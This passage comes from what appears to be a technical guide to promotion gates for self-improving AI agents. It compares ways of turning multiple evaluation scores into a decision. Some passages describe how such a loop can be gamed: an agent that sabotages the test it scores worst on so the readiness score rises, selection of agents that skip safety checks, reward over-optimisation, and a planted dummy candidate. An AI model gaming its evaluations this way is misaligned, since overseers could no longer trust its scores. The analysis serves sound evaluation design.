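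With many dimensions, this entry rule admits almost every candidate, so the selection has to be made some other way. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (2009) warns that some methods then effectively pick from the front at random. Always favouring certain objectives would separate the candidates, but the search might then miss solutions that people would have preferred.

### Weighted sums

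A weighted sum first puts every score on the same scale, here from 0 for the worst model in the table to 1 for the best:

scaled score = (value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

total = Σ weight × scaled score

The success rates span 10 points, and B's is 2 points above the lowest, so its scaled utility is 0.2. The weights below are an invented example of one team's choice.

| | Weight | Incumbent | A | B | C |
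|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.35 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Cost | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Latency | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Novelty | 0.10 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Disagreement | 0.10 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | **0.455** | **0.470** | **0.620** | **0.575** |

B wins, although its solve rate is only 2 points higher than the incumbent's. C comes second despite scoring zero on both disagreement and risk. Without B, the team would have replaced the incumbent with C, whose other scores make up for producing five times as many unsafe outcomes. No weighted sum can rule this out in general without a separate limit on unsafe outcomes.

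Its main advantage is that it always produces a ranking that uses all the scores. It also commits the team to exchange rates between the scores, which anyone can calculate from the weights. Here one point of success adds 0.035 to the total, as does saving 2.8 cents per task, so the team values each extra solved task at $2.80. The team also treats one more unsafe outcome in 1,000 tests as equal to about 3.4 fewer solved tasks. Few people would choose these numbers if asked directly, so it is worth calculating them before adopting the weights.

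Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, use a weighted sum to decide which version of an agent should build the next one:

total = 0.5 × success + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Cost above $10 and time above 300 seconds don't affect the score any further, and a run that hits the time limit has its total halved. On these fixed scales, an extra solved problem is worth $20, and running time counts at a rate of $120 an hour, more than three times the wage Sun and colleagues used to value users' waiting time.

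Those rates can change which version leads. Iteration 14 scored highest on a sample of SWE-bench tasks, at 53%, compared with 44% for iteration 12. But it cost $2.20 per problem instead of $1.58 and took 117 seconds instead of 104. Applying the formula to the published averages, with equal weight on the four benchmarks and no allowance for timeouts, gives iteration 12 a total of 0.67 and iteration 14 a total of 0.66. Preferring the cheaper version is defensible here, because the parent carries out the search, and the whole run of 15 iterations cost about $7,000. A team that cares only about the final agent's ability should give cost much less weight.

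Weighted sums also have a blind spot: some good candidates cannot win with any weights. Suppose three models have these scaled scores for utility and cost:

- Model 1: (1, 0)
- Model 2: (0, 1)
- Model 3: (0.45, 0.45)

With weight *w* on utility and 1 − *w* on cost, the three models' totals are *w*, 1 − *w* and 0.45. Either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so Model 3 never has the highest total. Yet neither of the other models dominates it, and a team might well prefer it to two models that are each the worst at something. Xie and colleagues call a point on the front "supported" if some weighting of quality against cost selects it, so Model 3 is unsupported. For the same reason, no fixed penalty for unsafe outcomes could select candidate A once candidate D was available.

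The blind spot matters less if the team can run two models at once. Sending half the tasks to Model 1 and half to Model 2 gives an average of 0.5 on both dimensions, which beats Model 3. But this works only for measures that are averages, such as success rate and cost. If half the requests go to a slow model, the service's p95 latency will be close to that model's.

### Limits, then one objective

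Another approach is to set limits on most dimensions and maximise the one that remains. Suppose the team in the example chooses these limits:

maximise utility subject to cost ≤ $0.15, p95 latency ≤ 5 s, negative flips ≤ 5%, unsafe outcomes ≤ 0.5%

A exceeds the limits on cost and latency, and C exceeds those on flips and unsafe outcomes. Only B and the incumbent remain, and the gate promotes B because it solves more tasks. This decision applies the risk limit to B's estimated risk of 0.3%. If the limit applies to the 95% upper bound of about 0.8%, the gate holds B for more tests.

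The main advantage of limits is that extra utility cannot make up for C's unsafe outcomes. Limits are also easier to discuss than weights. For example, a finance team can say what it will pay per task without having an opinion on negative flips.

Two limits can together exclude a more successful model even when relaxing either one alone would change nothing. In the example, A and C each break two limits, so a team that relaxed the limits one at a time would conclude that none of them affected the decision. But relaxing the cost and latency limits together would admit A, which scores 4 points higher than B on success. Testing limits in combination is therefore worthwhile, except for those that guard against serious harm.

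Borchert, Salinas and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, show how to find out what a limit costs. They built combinations of forecasting models under several latency limits, each time adding the most accurate model that still fitted. They then ranked the results for accuracy against other methods on 44 datasets, where a lower rank is better:

| Latency limit | Average accuracy rank |
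|---|---|
| 1 ms | 13.8 |
| 5 ms | 9.5 |
| 10 ms | 8.3 |
| 50 ms | 6.6 |
| 100 ms | 5.6 |
| None | 4.4 |

Raising the limit from 1 to 5 milliseconds improved results more than raising it from 5 to 100. A team with such a table can see where a tighter limit starts to make results worse. Borchert and colleagues also found that a model can meet a limit on average and still exceed it on particular datasets. The default version of one model exceeded 2.5 milliseconds on 17 of the 44 datasets. A service that handles several kinds of request should therefore check its limits on each kind.

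Because limits give no credit for doing better than required, a model with 83% success at $0.149 per task and 4.9 seconds would beat B, although B costs less than half as much and solves only one point less. Digalakis and colleagues deal with this by subtracting a cost penalty from utility while keeping the limits:

maximise utility − λ × cost, subject to the limits

Here λ is the amount of utility that one unit of cost is worth. The other model's success rate is one percentage point higher than B's. If a solved task earns 50 cents, that difference brings in an extra half a cent per task, but the other model costs 8.9 cents more per task, so B is the better choice.

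Their mathematical model, which assumes that a developer can trade one ability against another, also suggests how developers will respond to limits. Abilities that bring users little value for the effort they take end up exactly at the required minimum. When the budget is fully used, raising one of these minimums lowers the abilities not held at a minimum. Teams usually choose among finished models and cannot adjust them so smoothly, but the result matters if developers build new candidates to pass the gate. A team that allows 5% negative flips should then expect later candidates to come close to that limit.

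A softer version gives each dimension both a strict limit and a target. Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions*, took the idea from cancer clinicians, who balance the radiation dose to a tumour against the exposure of healthy organs. An option that misses a strict limit gets a value of minus infinity, so good scores elsewhere can't compensate. Beyond the target, improvement counts for less and less, and eventually for nothing. For latency, a team might reject anything over 6 seconds, give most of the credit for getting down to 4, and give no extra credit for going below 3. This flexibility requires the team to choose more numbers.

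Chen and colleagues' method returns a short list, and a person makes the final choice from it. In their tests, a list of five options kept more than 99% of the value available in the full set. This method would suit a gate that ends with a human decision.

### Lexicographic order

A **lexicographic order** compares models on one score first and uses the next score only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. A team might compare models on risk first, then utility, then cost. In the example, this order picks B, which has three unsafe outcomes, while the incumbent and A have four each. If utility comes first, C wins. If disagreement comes first, no candidate that breaks a working task can replace the incumbent.

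This order always puts safety first, but it lets tiny differences in safety outweigh large differences in the scores below it. B beats A because it has one fewer unsafe outcome. If the team treats three and four unsafe outcomes as a tie, A wins on utility.

Treating close scores as ties creates its own problem. Suppose success rates within 3 points count as equal and the cheaper model then wins:

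| | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 86% | $0.18 |
| Model Y | 84% | $0.12 |
| Model Z | 82% | $0.06 |

Y beats X and Z beats Y, because the scores in each pair are within 3 points and the cheaper model wins. But X beats Z, because X scores 4 points higher. The winner therefore depends on the order of the comparisons. To avoid this, the team can keep every model within 3 points of the best one and take the cheapest of those, which gives Y.

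Borchert and colleagues rank models in two steps to make a varied shortlist. They first put the models on the Pareto front in the top layer, those on the front of the remainder in the next, and so on. Higher layers always come first, and within a layer they start with a random model and repeatedly add the one least like those already chosen. Ten models chosen this way, using predicted scores, covered the range of accuracy and latency about as well as 27 chosen at random. In the example, all four models would share the top layer, so the first step would not separate them. The second step is useful only when the team wants several models.

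### Ratios and products

Valdes Gonzalez compares models that sort texts into fixed categories, using a score that divides accuracy by cost and shrinks as the wait gets longer:

score = (F1 / cost) × exp(−median latency / τ)

F1 is a standard measure of classification accuracy, and τ is the team's tolerance for delay. A model with a latency of τ gets 37% of the score it would get if it answered instantly. If we replace F1 with success rate and median latency with p95 latency, and set τ to 5 seconds, then in the example B scores 7.5, the incumbent 3.6, C 3.0 and A 1.4.

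Valdes Gonzalez prefers this to a weighted sum because weights are arbitrary and a gain on one measure can hide a loss on another. But the ratio has weights too, as taking logarithms shows:

log score = log F1 − log cost − median latency / τ

A model that costs twice as much must be twice as accurate to get the same score at the same speed. Accuracy cannot double once it is above 50%, while costs in the study varied more than a hundredfold, so cost almost entirely determines the ranking. DistilBERT, a small model, came first on all four datasets at all three values of τ. On the film-review dataset, it was the least accurate of the seven options, and it would have ranked above GPT-4o even with an F1 of 2%. Random guessing would get an infinite score because it costs nothing.

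DistilBERT may still be the right choice. GPT-4o, with no examples in its prompt, would classify about 34,000 more film reviews per million correctly than DistilBERT, for an extra $830, or 2.5 cents per additional correct review. Whether that is worth paying depends on the value of a correct answer, which the formula leaves out. Valdes Gonzalez presents the score as a practical aid and checks Pareto dominance alongside it.

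A ratio of value to cost is appropriate when a company has more tasks than it can pay for. Gans Combe notes that ranking items by this ratio is the textbook way to fill a shared budget. With $1,000, such a company would solve about 13,700 tasks with B and 7,500 with C. If it has only 1,000 tasks, C solves 80 more than B for an extra $60, or 75 cents per additional solved task. C would then be the better choice if each solved task were worth $10, but the ratio would still favour B.

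Multiplication can also work as a limit, if one factor is either 0 or 1. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) gives an agent eight hours to make a program run faster, then scores the result:

score = correctness (0 or 1) × share of running time saved

A program that runs ten times faster but gives a wrong answer scores zero. However, the benchmark averages the scores over 32 tasks, so success on one program can make up for failure on another. An agent that breaks three programs and saves 60% of the running time on the rest averages 0.54, ahead of one that breaks none and saves 50% on each. A team that wants to reject any agent that breaks a program needs a separate limit on failures.

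### The worst-dimension rule

The worst-dimension rule scores each model by the lowest of its scaled scores:

score = min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*₆)

A, C and the incumbent each score zero because each is the worst in the table on at least one dimension. B wins because its lowest score is 0.2, for utility. In the earlier example with two dimensions, the rule selects the balanced Model 3, which no weighted sum can do. Chen and colleagues use a refined version, augmented Chebyshev scoring, because it can also select such options. It scores an option mainly by its weakest dimension and adds a small amount for the others, which breaks ties.

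In its simple form, the rule uses only the weakest score. A candidate with 0.21 on every dimension would beat B, although B is better on five of the six and almost equal on the other. The rule also sets no minimum standard, so it may select a dangerous model if every candidate is dangerous. It therefore cannot replace a limit on risk.

### Which rule for which promotion

Pareto dominance on a few dimensions is a reasonable rule for *admission to the archive*. Storage is cheap, and a candidate that no other model dominates may have a strength worth building on. A team with enough storage can use a looser rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps every agent that can still edit code. In the example, all four models belong in the archive.

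*For choosing a parent*, a weighted sum or product of utility and novelty works well enough, because a poor choice usually wastes only one round of the search. The scores should set each agent's odds in a random draw. Robeyns and colleagues always use the top scorer, but the experiments with simulated robots suggest that a strong preference for top performers narrows the search. C would have the best odds here. Its descendants may inherit its unsafe behaviour, so each would need to meet the risk limit before going into service. An agent that might do damage during the search should not be a parent.

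*For live use*, the best starting point is to apply the limits first and then choose among the models that pass by a single objective, because a bad score on any dimension affects users. If several models pass and solve about the same number of tasks, a cost penalty can decide between them. Only candidate B could go into service under these limits, and it needs several thousand more adversarial tests first.

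## What is lost when the scores become a single number

The weighted sum puts B ahead of C, 0.620 to 0.575, but a slight change in the weights reverses that order, and so does adding to the table a candidate with no chance of winning.

### A small change in the weights

Suppose someone on the team thinks utility deserves a little more weight and risk a little less. B has a scaled score of 0.2 on utility and 1 on risk, so moving an amount δ of weight from risk to utility lowers its total by 0.8δ. C has 1 on utility and 0 on risk, so its total rises by δ. The gap of 0.045 closes when δ = 0.045/1.8 = 0.025:

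| Weight on utility | Weight on risk | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.620 | 0.575 |
| 0.375 | 0.175 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.596 | 0.605 |

With the weights in the last row, the gate would promote a model with five times as many unsafe outcomes as the incumbent. Few people could explain why utility should have a weight of 0.35 rather than 0.38. In the first row, one more unsafe outcome in 1,000 tests counts as much as 3.4 solved tasks, and in the second, as much as 2.7. Both figures are far too low if an unsafe outcome could mean leaking bank details.

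Moving 0.027 from risk to novelty, or 0.035 from cost to utility, would also bring C level. In general, B beats C when:

0.5 × (cost weight + latency weight) + 0.67 × disagreement weight + risk weight > 0.8 × utility weight + 0.67 × novelty weight

The original weights give 0.392 on the left and 0.347 on the right. Equal weights on all six dimensions would put B ahead, 0.70 to 0.50. A team can therefore try every set of weights that one of its members would defend. If the same model wins every time, the team doesn't need to agree on exact weights. Otherwise, its members have a real disagreement that a single total would hide.

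### A bad candidate that changes the winner

We now add candidate E and keep the weights the same. Nobody would promote E, which solves 80% of tasks, costs $0.18, has a p95 latency of 6 seconds, offers no novelty, breaks 9% of tasks and produces 100 unsafe outcomes.

| | Total without E | Total with E |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.455 | 0.465 |
| Candidate A | 0.470 | 0.480 |
| Candidate B | 0.620 | 0.620 |
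| Candidate C | 0.575 | 0.740 |
| Candidate E | – | 0 |

C now wins easily, although nothing about C has changed. The risk scale used to run from 3 unsafe outcomes to 20, and C's 20 was the worst result. With E in the table the scale runs to 100, so C's scaled risk score rises from 0 to 80/97 = 0.82. Each unsafe outcome now counts as much as 0.6 solved tasks instead of 3.4. E would have put C ahead with only 25 unsafe outcomes. A self-improvement loop produces many failed candidates, so one like E is likely to turn up by accident. Someone who wanted C promoted could also add one on purpose.

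Fixing the ends of each scale in advance, as Robeyns and colleagues do with $10 and 300 seconds, prevents a third model from affecting the comparison between two others. But the choice of range still acts as a weight. A risk scale from 0 to 20 penalises each unsafe outcome five times as heavily as one from 0 to 100, so it is safer to decide how many solved tasks would offset one unsafe outcome and calculate the weight from that.

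Benchmark designers have the same problem. *Absolute Ranking* (2024) discusses it for tests of optimisation algorithms, and *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often it happens with language models. The second study took published results on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and ranked models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and length of output. In world history, adding Llama 2 to a set of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from ahead of GPT-3.5 to behind it, even though Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude lost a place on speed. The study found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

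A majority vote among the metrics avoids these reversals, because the comparison of two models uses only their own scores. Its weakness is that the results can go round in a circle, as they did in formal logic:

| | Accuracy | Time | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 s | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 s | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 s | 1.00 bytes |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so the comparisons form a cycle in which no model beats both of the others on most measures. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 subjects.

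**Arrow's theorem**, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950, explains why switching methods does not get rid of the problem. Suppose a method takes each metric's ranking of three or more models and combines them into one ranking. We might want five things from it:

- It accepts any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, without cycles.
- If every metric prefers X to Y, the method does too.
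- The order of X and Y does not depend on any other model.
- No single metric always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no method can do all five. Average rank fails on the fourth and majority voting on the second.

The theorem is less of an obstacle to a promotion gate than it may seem. It covers methods that use only rankings, whereas a weighted sum on fixed scales also uses the size of each difference. Such a sum can meet all the other conditions, but the team has to decide how many seconds are worth one solved task. The theorem also requires the method to work for every possible combination of rankings, and real metrics are related to one another. Across all the sets of models and metrics Gordienko and colleagues tried, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, which is closer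 to a promotion decision, the figure was 81%.

*Better than Average* (2021) estimates each system's strength from its wins over others, counting each test example as a vote. With this method, adding a third system can in theory change the order of the first two. Such reversals become rarer with more votes, and the paper found none in its data once it used more than ten examples. A gate that counts six metrics as votes has too few to rely on that result.

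In the running example, majority voting selects B, which beats the incumbent and A on five of the six dimensions and C on four. Adding E does not change the result. However, the size of a win makes no difference, so B's one fewer unsafe outcome than the incumbent counts as much as 500 fewer would. Where no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend shortlisting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. This is a sensible fallback if a person can make the final choice.

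### When a measurement is missing

A total can also rise because nobody measured something. Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, describes a system that tests applications built on language models and combines up to six measures into a readiness score. Users choose among three sets of weights, with "SLA" standing for a service-level agreement, here a promised response time:

| | Cost-first | Risk-first | SLA-first |
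|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow success | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Policy compliance | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Faithfulness to sources | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Retrieval | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Cost | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Latency | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Maiorano tested three OpenAI models in 162 runs on two sets of questions to be answered from retrieved documents. With the SLA-first weights and five documents per question, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.808 on financial questions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.782 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.710. On scientific claims the models were nearly level, at 0.811, 0.798 and 0.798.

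GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 tied on the scientific claims, even though the weights were meant to favour speed and GPT-5.2's p95 latency was almost twice as long, at 6.2 seconds against 3.2. In another pair of runs with identical settings, GPT-5.2 took 8.1 seconds and scored 0.833, while GPT-4.1 took 2.7 seconds and scored 0.814. GPT-5.2 was more faithful to the documents, which by itself would put it about 0.02 ahead, roughly the actual gap. Both models must therefore have received almost the same latency score, perhaps because both met the target, so the 0.30 weight on latency did little to separate them.

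Not every measure exists for every task, so the score averages over the ones that are present:

readiness = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight, over the measures present

Suppose an application scores 0.9 on everything except policy compliance, where it scores 0.2. With the risk-first weights, its readiness is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725. If the policy test crashed and returned nothing, its readiness would be 0.9. Under this formula, losing a measurement raises a candidate's readiness whenever the missing score would have been below the average of the rest. A self-improving agent with access to its own test code could learn to make the test it scores worst on fail to run.

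The formula makes sense when a measure does not apply. An application that only sorts support tickets retrieves no documents, so it would be unfair to give it zero for retrieval. But the formula treats a broken test the same way as one that does not apply. Maiorano's measure of whether answers were relevant to the question came back empty in every run, so the score left it out. The comparison between the models was still fair, since all of them lacked the measure, but a model could have earned a high readiness score with faithful answers that did not address the question.

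The system lists missing measures beside the score, and its exported files record which measures were active. Policy compliance is also a separate hard gate, so an application that violates policy fails whatever its total. The gate is needed because complete failure on policy lowers the total by at most 0.25 under the risk-first weights. Without it, an application with 0 on policy and 0.9 on everything else would score 0.675 and beat one with 0.65 on everything.

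Maiorano tested the gate with deliberately worsened prompts. Removing key safety instructions cut policy compliance by more than 90 percentage points on both ticket collections. A subtler change to the customer-support prompt improved ticket sorting by 7 points and shortened p95 latency slightly, but caused policy violations on about five more of the 60 tickets. The gate rejected both changes. A hard gate protects users only if it never counts a missing policy result as a pass.

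### Losses inside an average

Utility is itself an average over tasks, so it hides some losses even before the six scores are combined. *Beneath the Surface*, by Wang and colleagues, is the most detailed study of this in self-improving agents. They kept the model, GPT-5.4, fixed and had four methods rewrite the harness around it. Each method started from two harnesses on each of two benchmarks, giving 16 lines of development. They then ran the final agent from each line, its "champion", eight times on every task and compared it with the agent it started from.

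| Average success and share of tasks solved at least once | Champions |
|---|---|
| Both rose | 8 |
| One rose and the other fell | 4 |
| Average success rose and the share stayed the same | 1 |
| Both fell | 3 |

Every champion solved 1 to 15 tasks that its starting version had never solved, and failed every attempt at 2 to 10 tasks that the starting version had solved at least once. Some of these differences are due to chance. An agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts at a task has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. If the same agent made two sets of eight attempts, there would be a 49% chance that exactly one set included a success.

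The records of individual attempts are better evidence that some losses were real. On one image-drawing task, a champion fell from six successes in eight attempts to one. It had started submitting a program that relied on a file in its own workspace, and the program failed when the evaluator ran it elsewhere. A champion from another line learned to avoid this mistake on the same task and went from two successes to six.

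Average success can also rise while an agent becomes worse in other ways. One champion on Terminal-Bench 2 raised its average success from 69.9% to 72.6%, but it solved fewer distinct tasks and cost 25% more per attempt. Champions that became more reliable often cost more, but the extra cost can be worth paying. On the banking tasks, another champion solved more tasks in four attempts than its starting version did in eight, for about 57% of the cost.

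A single score can also misjudge changes that affect one another. Wang and colleagues split the changes in eight champions into groups and added each group separately to the starting agent. For the Terminal-Bench champion just described, the starting agent scored 69.9%. Adding one group of changes lowered the score to 69.1% and adding the other lowered it to 68.0%, but adding both raised it to 72.6%. A gate that tested each group separately would have rejected both, although these differences are small enough for chance to play a part. There is stronger evidence that changes can interfere with each other. For two of the four banking champions, the combined gain was more than 6 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains, and the 95% intervals excluded zero.

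The top scorer was not the best parent in any of the study's four pools, and the average gain from the best parent ranged from −2.0 points in one banking pool to 19.6 in the other. An agent's own score does not show whether further improvement is possible in its pool.

Adding a limit on regression, the obvious response, can fail when the limit rests on too little data. The study's strict admission rule, which often discarded the best candidate, compared agents on about 20 tasks with two attempts each. It added up only the losses on tasks where the candidate did worse, and allowed an average loss of 0.05. On a task that an agent solves half the time, an exact copy of the agent would show an average loss of 0.19 by chance. Even on a task it solves 90% of the time, the average loss would be 0.08. The rule would therefore often have rejected an exact copy of the incumbent, so its poor record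 is not good evidence against regression limits with enough data behind them.

Wang and colleagues also built an improved method that still puts the score first. It uses regressions to choose between parents with equal scores, and admits a candidate that only matches its parent's score if the candidate is cheaper. It also diagnoses failures and proposes changes differently. It had the highest average success in all four settings, by 0.9 to 1.6 points. It lost fewer previously solved tasks than the method it was based on in three settings, and the same number in the fourth. The researchers designed it after studying the same benchmarks and ran it once per setting, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. Still, it is an example of a loop that keeps a main score and benefits from keeping the others too.

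*Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a benchmark of 27 models for spreadsheet-like data. A hypothetical model that came sixth on all 51 datasets would rank first overall under two common measures, average rank and Elo, a rating system from chess. Another that came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest would miss the top ten under four of the five main measures. A company that needs one model for everything may well prefer the model that always comes sixth. For an archive, this ranking is close to backwards, because the archive can limit each model to the data it handles well.

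### When the score becomes the target

The losses described so far would occur even if nobody tried to raise the score. When people do try, the score is subject to **Goodhart's law**, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, a high score on coding tasks is no longer a sign of a good programmer if reading the answer key is an easier way to get that score.

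*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this as a theorem. In its model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, and an AI system maximises an objective that includes only some of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

The first result is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could get a higher score by reducing it a little and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, so it would not have settled yet.

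Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the service starts with little of either and no attribute can fall below zero:

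| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Best state for people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Where optimisation ends | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The service really can improve at first. But if it passes through the middle row, a team watching only the objective will see its score rise from 10 to 14.1 and miss the fall in true utility from 20 to 14.1.

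The second result is that full optimisation lowers true utility without limit if two conditions hold. The first is, roughly, that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are a common reason the first condition holds, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while the sacrifices continue.

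These assumptions are strong, because they require the system to optimise fully, the objective never to change, and gains eventually to worsen something the score omits. A team that picks the best of three finished candidates applies very little optimisation pressure, while a loop that keeps the highest scorer for a thousand rounds applies much more and may, for example, select an agent that skips a safety check to save money. Many early improvements also involve no such trade-off, because a bug fix can make an agent better at everything.

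The damage in the theorem comes from leaving out things that matter. The theorem is sometimes used as an argument against single numbers, but it does not show that they cause the damage, since the person's true utility in the model is also a single number. A gate with six separate scores has the same weakness if it leaves out a seventh thing that matters.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to hold constant every attribute the objective omits, so that a suitable objective can only improve true utility. A guardrail metric, which must not get worse by more than a stated margin, does something similar, but a team can only guard attributes it knows about. The second remedy is to update the objective regularly so that it covers whatever people care about most at the time. In a self-improvement loop, this would mean reviewing the tests after every few promotions to look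 for anything that has become worse without affecting a score.

Later work found that an objective can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent with a final goal and an intermediate goal that is useful only as a step towards it. The agent can stay at the intermediate goal or go on to the final one, which brings a large reward but is followed by a long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the objective mistakenly gives the agent a twentieth of that reward for each step it stays at the intermediate goal. If the agent can reach the final goal less than once every 20 steps, it gets a higher average reward per step by never leaving the intermediate one.

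Novelty is an intermediate goal of this kind, useful in a parent but not in a finished product. C's total of 0.575 still includes 0.10 for novelty, because the team scored C for live use with the same formula it might have used to choose a parent.

Another approach is to limit how hard a system optimises, one of the proposed remedies listed in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). The paper cites Gao and colleagues (2022), who trained language models to maximise an imperfect reward score and checked them with a separate model that stood in for human judgement. As optimisation increased, the imperfect score kept rising, while the separate model's rating rose and then fell. A team can look for the same pattern by keeping some tests out of the optimisation loop. It should stop optimising if the score inside the loop keeps improving and the score on the outside tests does not.

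### The case for a single number

The best argument for combining the scores despite these problems is that every decision makes a trade-off, as does every limit on risk. A team that promotes B over A gives up 40 solved tasks per 1,000 to save $120 and one second of p95 latency, whether or not anyone writes this down. If the team doesn't calculate a total, it still makes this trade-off, but others will find it harder to see what the team thought a solved task was worth.

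Another reason to rank models by one fixed number is that it prevents the gate from cycling back to a model it has already replaced. In the earlier example of near ties, Y beat X, Z beat Y, and X beat Z. If these models came up one at a time as candidates against the incumbent, the gate could replace X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X again. At $20,000 for testing and migration each time, the company would spend $60,000 to return to X.

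A mathematical result also supports using a single number. If a team can compare any two of a finite set of models, and its preferences never go round in a circle, it can give each model a number so that a higher number always means a preferred model. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended this to choices with uncertain outcomes, which requires two more conditions. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not change which of the two is preferred, and no outcome may be so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every benefit. A decision-maker who meets all the conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a **utility function**. On this view, a team that cannot state its utility function either has one without knowing it or has inconsistent preferences.

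Finally, anyone can check explicit weights. Maiorano kept the readiness score simple partly for this reason and published the weights in the code. A committee that judges six scores without a formula may be influenced by who presented the candidate, and nobody can repeat its reasoning a year later. With a formula, a critic can point out that the team lets 3.4 solved tasks offset one unsafe outcome, and demand a better weight. The weight reversals at the start of this section can be read as an argument for weights, since nobody could have found them without a formula to test.

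Reinforcement learning researchers have had a similar debate. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that maximises food needs to see, remember, plan and deal with other squirrels. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that the reward should have several components. They argued that a single value cannot account for some aspects of intelligence, and that maximising a single value brings unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

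The claim by Silver and colleagues does little to support a weighted sum in a promotion gate. It concerns what a capable agent could learn from a reward, not whether a team can write down a number that captures what it wants. A squirrel's reward can produce impressive abilities without being good for anyone else. Vamplew and colleagues' position is more useful here because separate scores let a team revise its decision. If the price of computing doubles, a team that stored the six scores can recalculate its decision in a minute, while one that stored only "0.620" has to run the tests again.

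### Which objections apply to every single number

Several of the failures above happen because the formula was built carelessly. Fixed scales prevent a bad candidate like E from changing the winner, and a rule for missing results stops broken tests from raising a score. A formula that isn't a weighted sum can select a balanced candidate that no set of weights would. A formula can also enforce a hard limit by giving a score of minus infinity to any model that exceeds it.

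A formula can even put safety strictly first. With 1,000 tasks and whole numbers of unsafe outcomes, a team could use:

score = tasks solved − 1,001 × unsafe outcomes

If the penalty for unsafe outcomes is large enough, no gain in solved tasks could make up for one more of them. This method fails only if risk is continuous, because a difference in risk could then be too small for its penalty to outweigh the gain. Test results are counts, so this limitation rarely matters in practice.

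Any finite list of measurements can leave out something important, whether or not the scores are combined. This is a serious problem, but separate scores help somewhat because a person looking at them may notice a suspicious pattern, such as a sudden drop in cost for no obvious reason.

Two objections apply to every single-number score. Engineers cannot tell from the total why a candidate won, so they cannot use it to decide what to fix. A team also cannot adapt the total to another kind of promotion. Keeping the evaluation vector, which holds the separate scores, solves both problems and adds almost no overhead.

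The harder objection is that a team may not have complete preferences. Its members may be unable to say whether 80 more solved tasks are worth 17 more unsafe outcomes, and may remain just as unsure if the 80 becomes 81. If they were indifferent, one extra task would give them a preference. A single number must rank C above, below or level with B, so it cannot represent this uncertainty. The mathematical argument for utility functions does not help, because it assumes that the team can compare any two models. A gate can handle such cases by using a range of acceptable weights and promoting a model automatically only if it scores highest under all of them. If B scores higher under some weights and C under others, a person should decide after looking at both lists of scores.

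## Telling real differences from noise, once and over many rounds

Candidate B solved 820 of the 1,000 tasks and the incumbent solved 800. With a different 1,000 tasks, the incumbent might have solved more. A gate therefore needs a rule for how much evidence is needed to treat a lead as real, and the rule has to be stricter if the same kind of decision will be made dozens of times.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

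If the team treats the two results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.82 × 0.18/1,000) = 1.75 percentage points. If the models were equally good, B would still lead by 2 points or more about 13% of the time.

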